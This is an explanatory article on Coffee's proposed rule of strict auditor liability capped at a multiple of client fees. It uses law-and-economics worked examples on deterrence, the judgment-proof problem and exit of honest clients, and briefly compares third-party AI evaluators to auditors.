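# Strict gatekeeper liability capped at a multiple of fees

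## Gatekeepers, strict liability and the limit of what a firm can pay

Strict gatekeeper liability capped at a multiple of fees is a proposed legal rule for auditors and other firms that vouch for their clients. If a client did harm, the firm that had vouched for it would have to pay even if the firm had not been careless, but never more than a fixed multiple of the fees the client had paid it. John C. Coffee Jr., a professor at Columbia Law School, proposed the rule after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom in 2001 and 2002. Its reasoning comes largely from the economics of accident law, which studies how liability for harm changes what people do beforehand.

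### What a gatekeeper does

A company that wants to sell shares publishes accounts that investors have little means of checking. It hires and pays an auditor, an outside accounting firm, to examine its books and certify the accounts. The people who rely on the certificate are mostly investors, who pay the auditor nothing.

Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) uses "gatekeeper liability" to mean liability that falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. An auditor fits this description because a company needs the auditor's signature before investors will accept its false accounts. Coffee's narrower definition, quoted in Partnoy's *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (2004), is "a reputational intermediary who provides verification or certification services to investors." Several professions besides auditing meet it. Fox's *Gatekeeper Failures*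 (2008), a review of Coffee's book on gatekeepers, lists the investment bank that takes a company public, the lawyer who gives an opinion on a prospectus, the credit rating agency, and the analyst who recommends a share.

Fox also sees a weakness in the gatekeeper's dependence on the company's managers for its income. In theory the gatekeeper works for the investors, but thousands of scattered shareholders cannot hire or dismiss it, so the managers it is supposed to check do so instead.

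Some gatekeepers only certify quality, while others can also restrict access to the market, a distinction that Barnett's *Intermediaries Revisited* attributes to some scholars. An AI evaluator is an organisation outside an AI developer that tests the developer's systems or audits its safety practices. Its position is like the auditor's, because the developer grants the access and usually pays any fee, while customers, regulators and the public rely on the result. An evaluator controls access to the market if the developer needs its approval to release the system, and otherwise only certifies quality.

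### Strict liability and negligence

The standard economic comparison of liability rules owes much to Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. His *Liability for Accidents* (2005) defines the two basic rules. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for the harm, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the courts require, a standard lawyers call due care.

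In Shavell's model a party spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident is *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *h*. The best level of care for society is the one that makes *x + p(x)h* as small as possible. Suppose an auditor can choose among three levels of extra effort on an audit, and that a missed fraud would cost investors $10 million:

| Extra care | Chance of a missed fraud | Expected loss to investors | Care plus expected loss |
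|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $100,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| $300,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $400,000 |

The best choice is to spend $100,000 on extra care. A strictly liable auditor bears the full amount in the last column, so it chooses $100,000 in its own interest. Under negligence, suppose a court sets due care at $100,000. An auditor that meets the standard spends only that $100,000 and owes no damages, while one that takes no extra care pays $500,000 on average, so the auditor again chooses $100,000. The two rules produce the same care as long as courts measure care and harm correctly and the auditor can pay.

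Strict liability and negligence have different effects on how much of a risky activity people undertake. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the example of taxi drivers, who hit some pedestrians even when they drive carefully. Under negligence, careful drivers do not pay for these accidents, so fares leave out the cost, passengers take too many rides, and too many pedestrians get hurt. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover the expected harm and demand falls.

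An auditor's level of activity is largely a matter of which clients it accepts. In the table, $200,000 of expected loss remains even after proper care. Suppose the engagement is worth $150,000 to the auditor before the cost of that care. Under negligence, the auditor takes the client and clears $50,000. Under strict liability, it faces a cost of $300,000, made up of $100,000 for care and $200,000 in expected liability, so it declines the client or asks for a much higher fee. Strict liability therefore makes doubtful clients expensive even for a careful auditor.

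Strict liability also has a disadvantage when victims can affect the risk. Shavell's 1980 article shows that it gives them too little reason to limit their own exposure, because someone else covers their losses. Investors who expected full compensation from an auditor would have less reason to avoid a dubious company. No liability rule based only on the parties' care and the harm done leads both sides to the right level of activity, so the choice of rule depends on whose behaviour matters more.

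Strict liability also avoids the cost of proving fault. A court needs to establish only the harm and who caused it, whereas under negligence, as Shavell's 2005 survey points out, it must also work out what proper care would have been and what care the defendant took. Some kinds of care can't be observed afterward. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror; an auditor's equivalent might be how hard a junior accountant pressed a manager over an odd invoice. A court cannot enforce a standard for such care, but a strictly liable firm still has a reason to take it. Courts also make mistakes, and firms that fear a mistaken finding of negligence may take more precautions than the risk justifies.

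Partnoy's *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001) applied this to the securities market. American law let many gatekeepers escape liability by showing due diligence, meaning a reasonable investigation, and Partnoy argued that this defence led them to spend heavily on building a record for court. One of his cases was Aurora Foods, whose managers allegedly fooled their auditors by disabling accounting software and keeping a second set of books. The fraud would have been very costly for any gatekeeper to uncover, and Partnoy saw almost no social value in litigating whether the auditors should have caught it. But strict liability has an uncomfortable result here, because the auditors would have had to pay for a fraud that reasonable work might well have missed.

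It is less clear whether strict liability saves money overall. Shavell notes that victims bring more cases under strict liability because they need not consider whether the defendant was careless, but each disputed case probably costs more under negligence, so either rule could cost more in total. Several estimates he cites put administrative costs at a dollar or more for each dollar that reaches a victim.

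Courts usually apply negligence and keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) objects to confining it to unusual activities. Auditing is common and not dangerous in the way explosives are, so strict liability for auditors would depart considerably from ordinary law.

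### Why reputation seemed to be enough

Many scholars long thought gatekeepers needed little legal liability. A gatekeeper certifies many companies over many years, and its certificate is worth paying for only while investors believe it. An auditor that signed false accounts for one client would damage the reputation on which all its other fees depended. Partnoy cites Victor Goldberg, who argued in 1988 that reputation gave auditors enough incentive to detect fraud without liability to third parties.

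In a 2001 article, Partnoy argues that a gatekeeper will not necessarily protect its reputation just because it is valuable. He says a rational firm treats reputation like any other capital asset and will deplete it when that is profitable. In his example, a gatekeeper can earn a $5 fee by certifying that securities worth $25 are worth $50. Once investors discover the truth, they will discount its certifications and its future fees will fall. The gatekeeper still gains if the present value of the lost fees is below $5.

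Whether honesty is more profitable can depend on the discount rate. Suppose the false certificate would cost the gatekeeper $1 a year in fees for ten years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that loss is worth about $7.70 today and honesty is more profitable, but at 20 per cent it is worth about $4.20 and the false certificate is more profitable. Partnoy gives reasons why the effective rate inside a gatekeeper might be high. Employees on annual bonuses care more about this year's fees than about the firm's reputation in ten years, and a firm with heavy debts may have a high cost of capital. A gatekeeper close to leaving a market also has few future fees to lose.

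Share prices move for many reasons, so an investor who loses money often cannot tell whether the gatekeeper's judgement was bad. If buyers cannot tell good certification from bad even afterwards, a gatekeeper that cuts corners keeps its reputation.

Partnoy also points out that companies that issue shares have reputations too. If reputation were enough to keep people honest, investors could trust these companies directly and would not need gatekeepers. Anyone who thinks reputation works for gatekeepers but not for companies has to explain the difference. The main possible explanation is that gatekeepers return to the market more often, but Partnoy doubts that the difference is always large enough to matter to investors.

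He made this argument before Enron became the standard example, citing earlier failures such as Aurora Foods and the drugstore chain Rite Aid. The scandals of 2001 and 2002 provided far more evidence. According to Fox, hundreds of companies had to restate their accounts. Coffee's *Gatekeepers* (2006) examined why auditors, lawyers, analysts and rating agencies had failed to warn of the problems. In 2004 Partnoy wrote that he and Coffee agreed on the main point, that reputational pressure alone does not give gatekeepers adequate incentives.

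The scandals are strong evidence that reputation is not always enough to keep gatekeepers honest, but weaker evidence for any particular remedy. Fox, following Coffee's account of slow changes in the professions, concludes that reform has to go beyond changing the liabilities of existing gatekeepers. Partnoy's theoretical claim is only that it is sometimes rational for gatekeepers to sacrifice their reputations, and that how often depends on the market.

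### The judgment-proof problem

If reputation does not make gatekeepers careful enough, the law can make them pay for the harm, but only up to the value of their assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies parties that cannot pay everything they owe, which lawyers call judgment-proof. A firm with $3 million of assets can lose at most $3 million. Claims for $10 million and $10 billion would both bankrupt it, so the larger claim gives it no additional reason to be careful.

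If the auditor in the table has only those $3 million and is strictly liable, it expects to pay $150,000 with no extra care (5 per cent of $3 million). Its total cost is $160,000 with $100,000 of care and $330,000 with $300,000 of care, so its cheapest choice is now no extra care. These figures stay the same if the investors' loss rises from $10 million to $10 billion, although $300,000 of care would then be by far the best choice for society.

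The limit on what a firm can pay leads to too little care and too much risky activity. Shavell illustrates the second with an electric utility that owns $100 million of assets and is considering a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions. The utility may build the plant simply because it would never bear most of the loss.

Shavell found the care problem less severe under negligence, because a firm that meets the standard escapes liability, whereas care under strict liability only makes liability less likely. In the example, the auditor with $3 million would meet a due care standard of $100,000, since falling short would cost it $150,000 on average. Any auditor with more than $2 million in assets would do the same, while strict liability induces that care only above about $3.3 million. But negligence also fails once the harm is large enough. If investors stood to lose $10 billion,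 a court would set due care at $300,000, and the auditor would do better to ignore the standard and risk its $3 million.

The ranking of the two rules depends partly on Shavell's assumption that care is effort, which does not reduce the firm's assets. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, finds greater care under strict liability when care costs money. Negligence keeps its advantage in the example either way, because $100,000 is a small part of $3 million, but the disagreement is a reason not to generalize the ranking.

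Shavell considered several remedies, none of them complete. Compulsory liability insurance makes the firm pay for the full expected loss through its premium. It also encourages care if the insurer can observe precautions and price them, but otherwise the firm may take less care than before. A firm with few assets has little reason to buy cover voluntarily, because much of the premium pays for losses it would never have borne. Lawmakers could instead require a minimum level of assets, but this excludes some firms that ought to operate. Shavell's example is a chemical plant with expected losses of about $100,000 and possible losses of several million. Requiring $2 million of assets would exclude owners willing to pay the $100,000.

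Another of his remedies is to extend liability to someone else who has assets at stake and some control over the injurer. This is a large part of the case for gatekeeper liability, because a company exposed as a fraud often has little left to pay its investors, while its auditor may still be solvent. But Partnoy observed in 2001 that companies often have far more assets than the gatekeepers they hire. An auditor made liable for the whole loss may therefore be unable to pay it either.

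If a gatekeeper is liable for the full harm, the part beyond its assets gives it no further reason to take care, while a single bad client can bankrupt it, and that risk may drive sound firms out of the business. If it is liable only for a sum it can comfortably survive, it may earn more than that sum by acquiescence, which means knowingly letting a client's wrongdoing pass. Coffee's cap is intended to be large enough to make acquiescence unprofitable and small enough for the gatekeeper to pay.

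## The proposal: liability without fault, up to a multiple of the client's fees

Coffee (2004), in *Gatekeeper Failure and Reform*, proposed capping what auditors must pay when a client's accounts turn out to be false. His reasons for rejecting the simpler rule, which would make auditors pay everything investors lose, explain most features of the cap. He feared that full liability would drive away honest clients and solvent auditors, and that investors with weak claims could extract large settlements from the firms that stayed.

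### The case against full liability

An auditor that expects to pay damages raises its fees to cover them. This would do little harm if it could charge each client according to its risk. But a company planning a fraud looks much like an honest one when it hires the auditor, so both pay the same fee. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, warned that a higher fee may drive out only the law-abiding clients. An honest company wants an audit because it makes capital cheaper. A dishonest one also expects to profit from the fraud, so it may be willing to pay much more.

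Suppose 100 companies want an audit that costs $1 million to carry out, and ten of them are dishonest. Each fraud costs investors $40 million and has a 50% chance of being discovered, so each dishonest client exposes its auditor to an expected liability of $20 million. Forty of the honest companies would pay up to $2.5 million for an audit, the other fifty up to $4 million, and the dishonest ones up to $25 million. Competition keeps the fee just high enough to cover the auditors' costs.

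| Companies still buying audits | Dishonest ones among them | Expected liability per client | Fee | Who leaves at that fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | $2.0 million | $3.0 million | 40 honest companies |
| 60 | 10 | $3.3 million | $4.3 million | 50 honest companies |
| 10 | 10 | $20 million | $21 million | nobody |

With no liability, the fee would be $1 million and all 100 companies would buy an audit. Full strict liability raises the fee to $3 million, and 40 honest companies decide not to buy one. Since federal law requires public companies to file audited accounts, those 40 stay off the public market. The same $200 million of expected liability is then spread over 60 clients, so the fee rises again and the remaining honest companies leave too. No real market would settle at the last row, because investors would soon learn to distrust every audited company, but a market could lose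 many honest companies before it reached that point.

The table assumes that auditors respond to dishonest clients only by charging higher fees. But heavier liability also gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor their clients and stop wrongdoing, and Hamdani weighs this benefit against the loss of honest clients. Suppose the auditors could identify and reject eight of the ten dishonest companies by spending another $500,000 per applicant. They would spend $50 million on screening and $92 million on auditing the companies they accepted, and would expect to pay $40 million for the two frauds they missed. The fee would be just under $2 million, and every honest company would stay. The damage from full liability therefore depends on how cheaply auditors can tell honest clients from dishonest ones.

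It also depends on which clients value the audit most. If the dishonest companies had been unwilling to pay more than $2.5 million and all the honest ones had been willing to pay $4 million, the first increase would have driven out the dishonest ones. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) studies a similar problem, in which a platform connects users with firms, some of them harmful. The platform need not be liable if those firms can pay in full for the harm they do. If they cannot, making the platform pay the rest gives it more reason to raise its prices and to invest in auditing that deters and detects harmful firms. Hamdani claimed only that higher prices may drive out the wrong clients, so the papers are compatible, but the later one is a reason not to treat that outcome as inevitable.

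Full liability also affects who is willing to work as an auditor. In the example, a client picked at random brings a 5 per cent chance of a $40 million claim, which costs a solvent firm $2 million on average. The same client costs a judgment-proof firm with only $3 million of assets $150,000, so that firm could break even on a fee of $1.15 million, while the solvent firm needs $3 million. Coffee expected solvent firms to leave the business and thinly capitalised ones to enter it. Investors would then be entitled to larger damages, but from firms with less money to pay them. Departures would also be a problem for the large-audit market because only four big firms remained after the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor.

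An auditor can also stay in business but stop offering the services that expose it to claims. Cunningham, in the *Minnesota Law Review*, counts this among the limits of liability as a remedy, because the threat of liability discourages gatekeepers from desirable work such as fraud detection. Strict liability should weaken this response, since an auditor that pays for every fraud it misses gains nothing by not looking. It would not have this effect if the law let auditors exclude fraud from their promises by contract.

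Coffee still worried about mistaken verdicts. Strict liability removes disputes about the auditor's carelessness, but a court can still be wrong about whether the client misled anyone. Suppose an auditor worth $1 billion faces a $5 billion claim with a 2 per cent chance of success. The claim costs the firm $20 million on average, which is 2 per cent of its value, but partners who would lose their livelihoods along with the firm might pay $50 million or $100 million to settle. Investors' lawyers know this, so even a weak claim can be worth bringing.

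Something like this may have happened in the litigation over Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company. *Why Do Auditors Fail?* (Coffee 2019) recounts that a federal judge had dismissed the claims against its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), but the firm still contributed $50 million when Petrobras settled for $3 billion, simply to avoid an appeal. Auditors can survive large awards, however. PwC stayed in business after a trial court ordered it in 2018 to pay $625.3 million for failing to detect a $2.3 billion fraud at Colonial Bank in Alabama. The danger Coffee described is more plausible for a company the size of Enron, where full liability would have been more than a hundred times that award.

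Some scholars thought auditors should face less liability. Pritchard (2005), in *The Irrational Auditor and Irrational Liability*, argued that reducing it in certain areas might make accounts more accurate and useful, or keep them as accurate at lower cost. Coffee wanted auditors to be liable more often than they were, and addressed the dangers by capping the amount they would owe.

### How the rule works

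Coffee's aim, in words that Partnoy quotes, was "to convert the gatekeeper into an insurer" whose policy is "capped at a realistic level." When the auditor certifies the accounts, it also promises to pay investors up to a stated sum if the client turns out to be liable for misleading them. If the policy works like an ordinary insurance policy with a limit, the payment is the smaller of two amounts:

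payment = min(*D*, *m* × *F*)

Here *D* is the client's damages, *F* is the fee base and *m* is the multiple. Partnoy instead reads the rule as a flat charge of *m* × *F*, which the auditor would owe even if the fraud did only $100 of harm. The formula fits Coffee's description better, because an insurer does not normally pay more than the loss.

The auditor becomes liable when its client is liable. Investors have to show that the company misled them, but they do not have to examine what the auditor's staff asked, checked or wrote down.

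Lawmakers would have to decide whether a settlement counts as a finding of liability. Companies settle most securities class actions, which are suits on behalf of everyone who bought the shares during a certain period, so a rule that required a verdict would seldom apply. If settlements do count, the client's managers can make the auditor liable by agreeing to settle. The auditor would need some right to contest the settlement, which would bring back part of the litigation that strict liability is supposed to avoid.

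The fee base is the highest annual revenue that the auditor received from the client, directly or indirectly, over the last several years. Using the highest year prevents an auditor that begins to suspect a client from lowering its exposure by cutting the current fee. Suppose an auditor earns $9 million from a client in one year and $2 million in each of the next three, and the fraud comes out at the end of the fourth year. With a multiple of ten, the cap is $90 million. It would be only $20 million if it were based on the last year's fee, or $37.5 million if it were based on the four-year average. Counting indirect revenue makes it harder to hide payments by sending them through an affiliate.

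The cap would be much higher if it counted consulting fees as well as audit fees. Partnoy cites a study of 1,240 American companies that found an average annual audit fee of $1.3 million and an average consulting fee of $3.2 million. Ten times the audit fee is $13 million, while ten times the two together is $45 million. One explanation for audit failure, which Coffee discusses in his 2019 paper, is that firms sell audits cheaply to win more profitable consulting work. If so, a cap based on audit fees alone would be low for the auditors with the most reason to please their clients.

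Consulting income is an unreliable base for the cap, though. Coffee noted that by 2019, rules barred auditors from much consulting for the companies they audit. Such a ban removes a conflict of interest, but it also lowers the cap unless lawmakers raise the multiple to compensate.

Coffee used a multiple of ten "for purposes only of illustration," so an objection to that number does not defeat the rule. In the market of 100 companies above, a cap of ten times the fee would lower the fee from $3 million to $2 million. The auditor would then owe $20 million for each fraud that surfaces, instead of $40 million. The auditors expect five of the ten frauds to surface, so they expect to pay $100 million, or $1 million per client. Adding the $1 million cost of the audit gives the $2 million fee. All the honest companies stay, but investors recover only half of their losses from the auditor when a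 fraud surfaces.

The auditor need not bear the whole cost of the policy. According to Partnoy, Coffee would let the parties arrange insurance or indemnification, a promise by someone else to reimburse the auditor. Insurance spreads the cost of one bad client over many firms and years, but Shavell warned that it can also make the auditor less careful. A client's promise to reimburse the auditor is worth little after a fraud.

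Financial markets are another possible source of money. As an alternative to caps on damages, Cunningham (2007), in *Securitizing Audit Failure Risk*, proposed securitisation, which packages the risk into securities so that the investors who buy them bear the losses. If these investors could absorb losses far beyond an auditor's own capital, a low cap would be less necessary.

### A minimum policy that becomes a maximum

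Coffee's multiple is both a minimum and a cap. The law would set the smallest policy that an auditor may issue. Since the auditor owes nothing beyond its policy, this minimum is also the most it can lose, unless it agrees to a larger policy. If the minimum for some client is $20 million, the auditor cannot offer $5 million, but it can offer $50 million to show confidence in the client and will then owe up to that amount.

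Coffee had several reasons for wanting the law, not the parties, to set this minimum. Because there were so few large audit firms, he thought they were unlikely to "compete vigorously and accept liability significantly above any minimum required threshold." During a stock market bubble, investors might not care how much liability an auditor had accepted. A client also gains little from its auditor's liability if its own liability stays the same, and its managers may prefer an auditor with little liability because that auditor will be easier to talk into risky accounting.

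Partnoy was more hopeful about competition, since each auditor's commitment would be a single published number that investors could easily compare. He took the point about managers more seriously, and gave it as the main reason no scheme should let the parties choose very low liability or none. If Coffee was right that auditors would rarely go above the minimum, the legal multiple would fix nearly every auditor's liability, and competition would do little to correct a multiple that lawmakers had set too low.

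### What the rule would have paid

Coffee applied the rule to Enron, which had paid Arthur Andersen $52 million in fees. He compared a cap of ten times those fees, $520 million, with investors' losses of about $80 billion. The cap would have covered 0.65 per cent of the losses. Covering all of them would have taken a multiple of more than 1,500, which no accounting firm could have paid. Since the rule would have compensated Enron's investors very little, any case for it in a disaster of that size has to rest on how the threat of losing ten years' fees affects an auditor's conduct beforehand.

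In Coffee's smaller example, a client pays $2 million in fees and the cap is $20 million. Partnoy reports that Coffee relied on PwC's estimates of the average securities class action settlement, which were $14.2 million for 1996 to 2000 and $25.1 million for the first eight months of 2003. A $20 million policy would have covered the earlier average in full and about four-fifths of the later one. Settlements usually fall well short of what investors lost, so even this policy would not fully compensate them, but it would contribute a substantial amount, unlike the Enron policy.

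The court in the Colonial Bank case awarded $625.3 million without any rule of strict liability. With a multiple of ten, an auditor would owe that much only if its highest annual revenue from the client had been about $62.5 million, which is more than Enron paid Andersen. A large auditor might therefore owe less under Coffee's rule than under existing law when its fault is easy to prove. Auditors who did careful work and missed the fraud anyway would lose most from the change.

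### Why the rule covers auditors and not lawyers or analysts

Coffee would not extend strict liability to lawyers or securities analysts, because their judgements are less exact than an auditor's. *Differentiating Gatekeepers* (Laby 2006) quotes Coffee's description of the auditor's world as "relatively precise and rule bound." An auditor checks a record of past events against published accounting rules. Coffee called the analyst "essentially a prognosticator whose predictions about the future are frequently wrong." Strict liability for bad recommendations would make analysts insure investors against ordinary market losses, since a share can fall even when the analyst's work was excellent.

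The argument for leaving out lawyers is weaker. It rests on the fact that lawyers often have to advise on whether a fact is important enough to disclose, and competent lawyers disagree about such questions. Coffee proposed new gatekeeping duties for lawyers but appeared to prefer liability based on fault. Partnoy replied that many of the arguments for strict liability apply to lawyers too. He also warned that the line between financial and other disclosures is blurry, so lawyers could argue that a disputed statement fell outside their responsibility.

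Laby instead distinguishes auditors from lawyers by whom they are supposed to serve. A lawyer is the client's adviser and advocate. An auditor has a public responsibility that overrides its relationship with the client, as the Supreme Court held in a 1984 case involving the accounting firm Arthur Young. Laby argues that gatekeepers who are meant to promote the client's ends judge the client less accurately because of unconscious bias. But he counts analysts as independent, along with auditors, so his distinction does not support Coffee's exclusion of analysts.

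Laby also points out that much of accounting requires judgement. Auditors must check that accounts follow the technical rules and also decide whether they "fairly present" the company's position. The difference in precision between auditing and the other professions is therefore one of degree.

Under Coffee's distinction between auditors and analysts, an AI evaluator's work can resemble either. A report that a system passed a set of tests is like an audit, because another organisation with the same access could repeat the tests. A judgement that the system will be safe once millions of people use it is closer to an analyst's forecast. On Coffee's reasoning, strict liability would suit an evaluator better if it vouched only for its test results, although the harm that matters most would come from the system's behaviour after release.

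### The fallback: auditors prove their own care

Coffee also proposed a more modest reform in case lawmakers would not accept strict liability. It follows Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers false statements in the registration statement, the document a company files before it sells new shares to the public. Under Section 11, the company is liable without fault, while its auditor is liable for the accounts it certified unless it proves due diligence. Coffee's fallback would likewise make auditors liable unless they could prove they had taken care.

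Investors who buy shares later on the open market usually have a harder task, because they generally have to sue for securities fraud and prove that the auditor knew the accounts were false or was reckless about it. They also cannot sue the auditor for assisting the company's fraud. Laby notes that the Supreme Court ruled out such private suits in 1994, and that Congress later allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, to sue for such assistance again, but not investors.

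The burden of proof decides cases where the evidence is poor. In a hypothetical set of 100 lawsuits over false accounts, the evidence shows that the auditor was careful in 40 and careless in 20, and is too thin to tell in the other 40. Auditors pay in 20 cases if investors must prove carelessness, in 60 if auditors must prove care, and in all 100 under strict liability. Placing the burden on auditors is reasonable because they hold the working papers and employ the people who did the work.

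This rule would keep much of strict liability's pressure on auditors while sparing those that can show they did their job. But it would bring back the cost of arguing about fault, including the spending on records for court that Partnoy criticised.

### Coffee's later proposals

In his later work, Coffee also pursued reforms that did not depend on raising auditors' liability. According to Fox, Coffee's 2006 book recommended that outside lawyers certify the periodic reports that companies file with the SEC. This developed the part of the 2004 article on lawyers. Fox agreed that these reports needed to improve but thought lawyers were the wrong people to certify them. He preferred an investment bank that would face "measured liability" if it failed to investigate adequately. Because the bank would pay only when it was at fault, Fox's proposal is closer to Coffee's fallback than to strict liability.

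Coffee returned to auditors in the 2019 paper, which he had first given as a lecture in London. He cited figures from the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators, whose members found deficiencies in 40 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2017, down from 47 per cent in 2014. An audit can be deficient without missing a fraud, but Coffee took the figures as a sign of a pervasive problem with quality. He explained the problem by suggesting that managers may prefer a deferential and perfunctory audit to an aggressive one. If they do, an auditor gains little by doing better work and competes by cutting its costs.

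He proposed that the audit regulator grade auditors publicly on a curve, so that it could not give everyone a high mark. A minority of shareholders, perhaps those with 10 per cent of the shares, could then propose a replacement auditor for a vote. Both measures would make auditors answer more directly to investors.

Coffee did not present these ideas as a retraction of capped liability. He wrote that lawsuits hold auditors accountable to some degree in the United States, but that British and European rules discourage investors from suing together. His 2004 rule would be hard to use there unless those rules changed or a regulator collected the money. A $20 million policy would do little for thousands of small shareholders if each had to sue separately, because few would have lost enough to justify going to court.

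## When a capped penalty deters and when it does not

An auditor can fail investors by acquiescence, when it learns of a fraud and signs the accounts anyway, or by carelessness, when it does too little work to find the fraud. Under Coffee's rule, it owes the same sum in both cases, because liability does not depend on what it knew. An auditor tempted to acquiesce weighs that sum against what the client will pay it to stay quiet, while a careless one weighs it against the cost of doing more work. A cap tied to fees keeps pace with the client's payments, but it may not do so with the cost of careful work.

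### Acquiescence

Coffee took from the economic theory of crime in Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) the rule that the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, must exceed the expected gain. Partnoy cites the same paper for a different test, under which the expected penalty should equal the expected harm to society. Lawmakers can apply Coffee's test without estimating that harm, because they have to know only what the auditor stands to gain and how often such failures come to light.

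As before, *F* is the fee base and *m* the multiple. Let *q* be the detection probability, meaning the chance that the auditor's failure comes to light and leads to payment, and let *g* be the gain from acquiescence, measured in years of fees. If the client's damages are at least as large as the cap and the auditor can pay it, the penalty deters acquiescence when

*q* × *m* × *F* > *g* × *F*, which simplifies to *q* × *m* > *g*

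A small fee does not by itself weaken the rule, because both the cap and the gain from acquiescing scale with the fee. If the cap is ten times the annual fee, an auditor that earns $100,000 a year from a client faces a maximum penalty of $1 million, and one that earns $10 million faces a maximum of $100 million. If each would gain one year's fee by acquiescing, the rule deters both once the probability of detection exceeds 10 per cent.

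The number of years of fees at stake matters much more. Suppose an auditor who refused to sign would lose a client that would otherwise have paid the same fee for ten more years. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, those payments are worth about 6.7 years' fees today, so the detection probability would have to be above 67 per cent. The table gives the break-even probability for other cases at the same discount rate.

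| Gain from acquiescence | Value today, in years of fees | Multiple of 5 | Multiple of 10 | Multiple of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year's fee | 1.0 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Fees for three years | 2.6 | 52% | 26% | 13% |
| Fees for ten years | 6.7 | never deters | 67% | 34% |
| Fees for ever | 12.5 | never deters | never deters | 63% |

Interest rates change these figures. At 4 per cent, ten years of fees are worth 8.1 years of fees today, and the break-even probability under a multiple of ten rises to 81 per cent. Partnoy asked whether a regulator would have to keep revising the multiple for this reason.

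The table probably overstates the temptation for a whole firm, because it counts the entire fee as gain and ignores the cost of doing the work. If a fifth of the fee is profit, ten years of fees are worth only 1.3 years' fees to the firm, and a penalty of ten times the annual fee deters when the chance of paying it is above about 13 per cent. The table's figure is closer to the truth for a partner whose career depends on one client.

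Delay weakens deterrence. If the auditor collects ten years of fees and the fraud surfaces only at the end, a penalty of ten years' fees is worth 4.6 years' fees at the start. That is less than the 6.7 years' fees the auditor stood to gain, so on these figures even certain detection would not deter it. If the fraud surfaces early, the fees also end early, which makes acquiescence less attractive.

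### What changes the detection probability

Strict liability raises the detection probability, because investors no longer have to prove what the auditor knew. Suppose half of all frauds come to light, and investors can prove the auditor's knowledge in one in five of those cases. A rule that requires such proof gives a detection probability of 10 per cent, while strict liability gives 50 per cent. Under strict liability, a cap of ten years' fees then produces an expected penalty of five years' fees. The rule that requires proof would need damages of fifty years' fees to match it. The best argument for accepting a cap in exchange for strict liability is that the auditor is much more likely to have to pay, even though the payment is smaller.

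The probability also depends on how the state pursues the wrongdoers. Huang (2023), in *An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior*, treats gatekeepers like potential victims of crime, who take precautions to avoid a loss. Suppose a regulator catches 50 per cent of fraudulent companies and fines each $10 million, then switches to catching 25 per cent and fining each $20 million. The expected fine stays at $5 million, but the auditor's expected penalty falls from five years' fees to two and a half because its cap has not changed. Huang concludes that gatekeepers whose job is to turn wrongdoers away will do less of it when the state shifts from detection to heavier punishment. A multiple that lawmakers chose under one enforcement policy may therefore be too low under the next.

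When a fraud surfaces, the auditor may also lose its reputation, and the cap does not limit that loss. *Auditor Reputation Losses, Legal Liability Damages, and Standards* (Rothenberg, 2016) models an auditor that is unsure of its own ability and fears that the market will think less of it. The prospect of losing future clients gives it some reason to do costly work even without legal liability. If exposure would cost a firm other business worth five years of the client's fees, a cap of ten times fees deters as much as a cap of fifteen would alone, and the 67 per cent in the table falls to 45. The same loss of business is a larger multiple of a small client's fee than of a big one's, so reputation deters auditors most from acquiescing to small clients.

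### Payments that the fee base leaves out

The fee cancels out only if everything the auditor gains counts toward the cap. Let *B* be the value of any benefit outside the fee base. The penalty now deters when

*q* × *m* > *g* + *B* / *F*

A small fee weakens the rule when the gatekeeper also gains from business that the cap does not count. Suppose an auditor earns $100,000 a year from a client and would gain that fee plus $2 million of uncounted business. Its total gain is $2.1 million, but a penalty capped at ten times the annual fee is at most $1 million, so the penalty could not deter the auditor even if the failure were certain to be discovered.

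Consulting income could produce the same gap. Suppose an auditor gives in to a client to keep both the audit fee and the consulting fee for one year. On the average fees that Partnoy cites, a cap of ten times the audit fee deters the auditor only if the probability of having to pay is above 35 per cent. If the cap is ten times both fees combined, that probability needs to be above only 10 per cent.

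Partnoy worried that managers might in effect bribe a gatekeeper with high fees today and low expected liability in future. Coffee bases the cap on the highest annual fee, which gives some protection. An extra $1 million in the highest-fee year raises the cap by $10 million, so the auditor loses by accepting it if the detection probability is above 10 per cent. But a client could promise an extra $1 million every year for ten years. That promise is worth $6.7 million to the auditor today and still raises the cap by only $10 million, so the auditor gains unless the detection probability is above 67 per cent.

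### The $50 billion example

Coffee used an extreme case to explain why he preferred a multiple of fees to a share of the client's damages. A very large company pays its auditor $10 million, and accounting irregularities then cut its market value by $50 billion. An auditor responsible for 10 per cent of that loss would owe $5 billion, 500 times its fee. If the auditor gained one year's fee by acquiescing in the irregularities, that liability would deter it whenever the probability of detection exceeded 0.2 per cent. With ten years of fees at stake, the threshold would be 1.3 per cent. Under Coffee's cap, the auditor would owe $100 million, and the thresholds would rise to 10 per cent for one year's fee and 67 per cent for ten years of fees.

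Coffee considered the $5 billion too severe. Partnoy answered that a company's legal liability would probably be only a fraction of the fall in its market value. If this company paid investors $1 billion, a 10 per cent share would be $100 million, the same as the cap. The $5 billion figure therefore exaggerates the practical difference between the two rules, though the size of that difference depends on what courts award.

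A penalty that applies only to acquiescence also seems unlikely to be too severe. Society gains nothing when an auditor knowingly signs false accounts, so a heavy penalty discourages nothing useful. But if an auditor must pay the same $5 billion when it did not know the accounts were false, it may do excessive checks or refuse large clients altogether.

### A fraud the auditor finds too late

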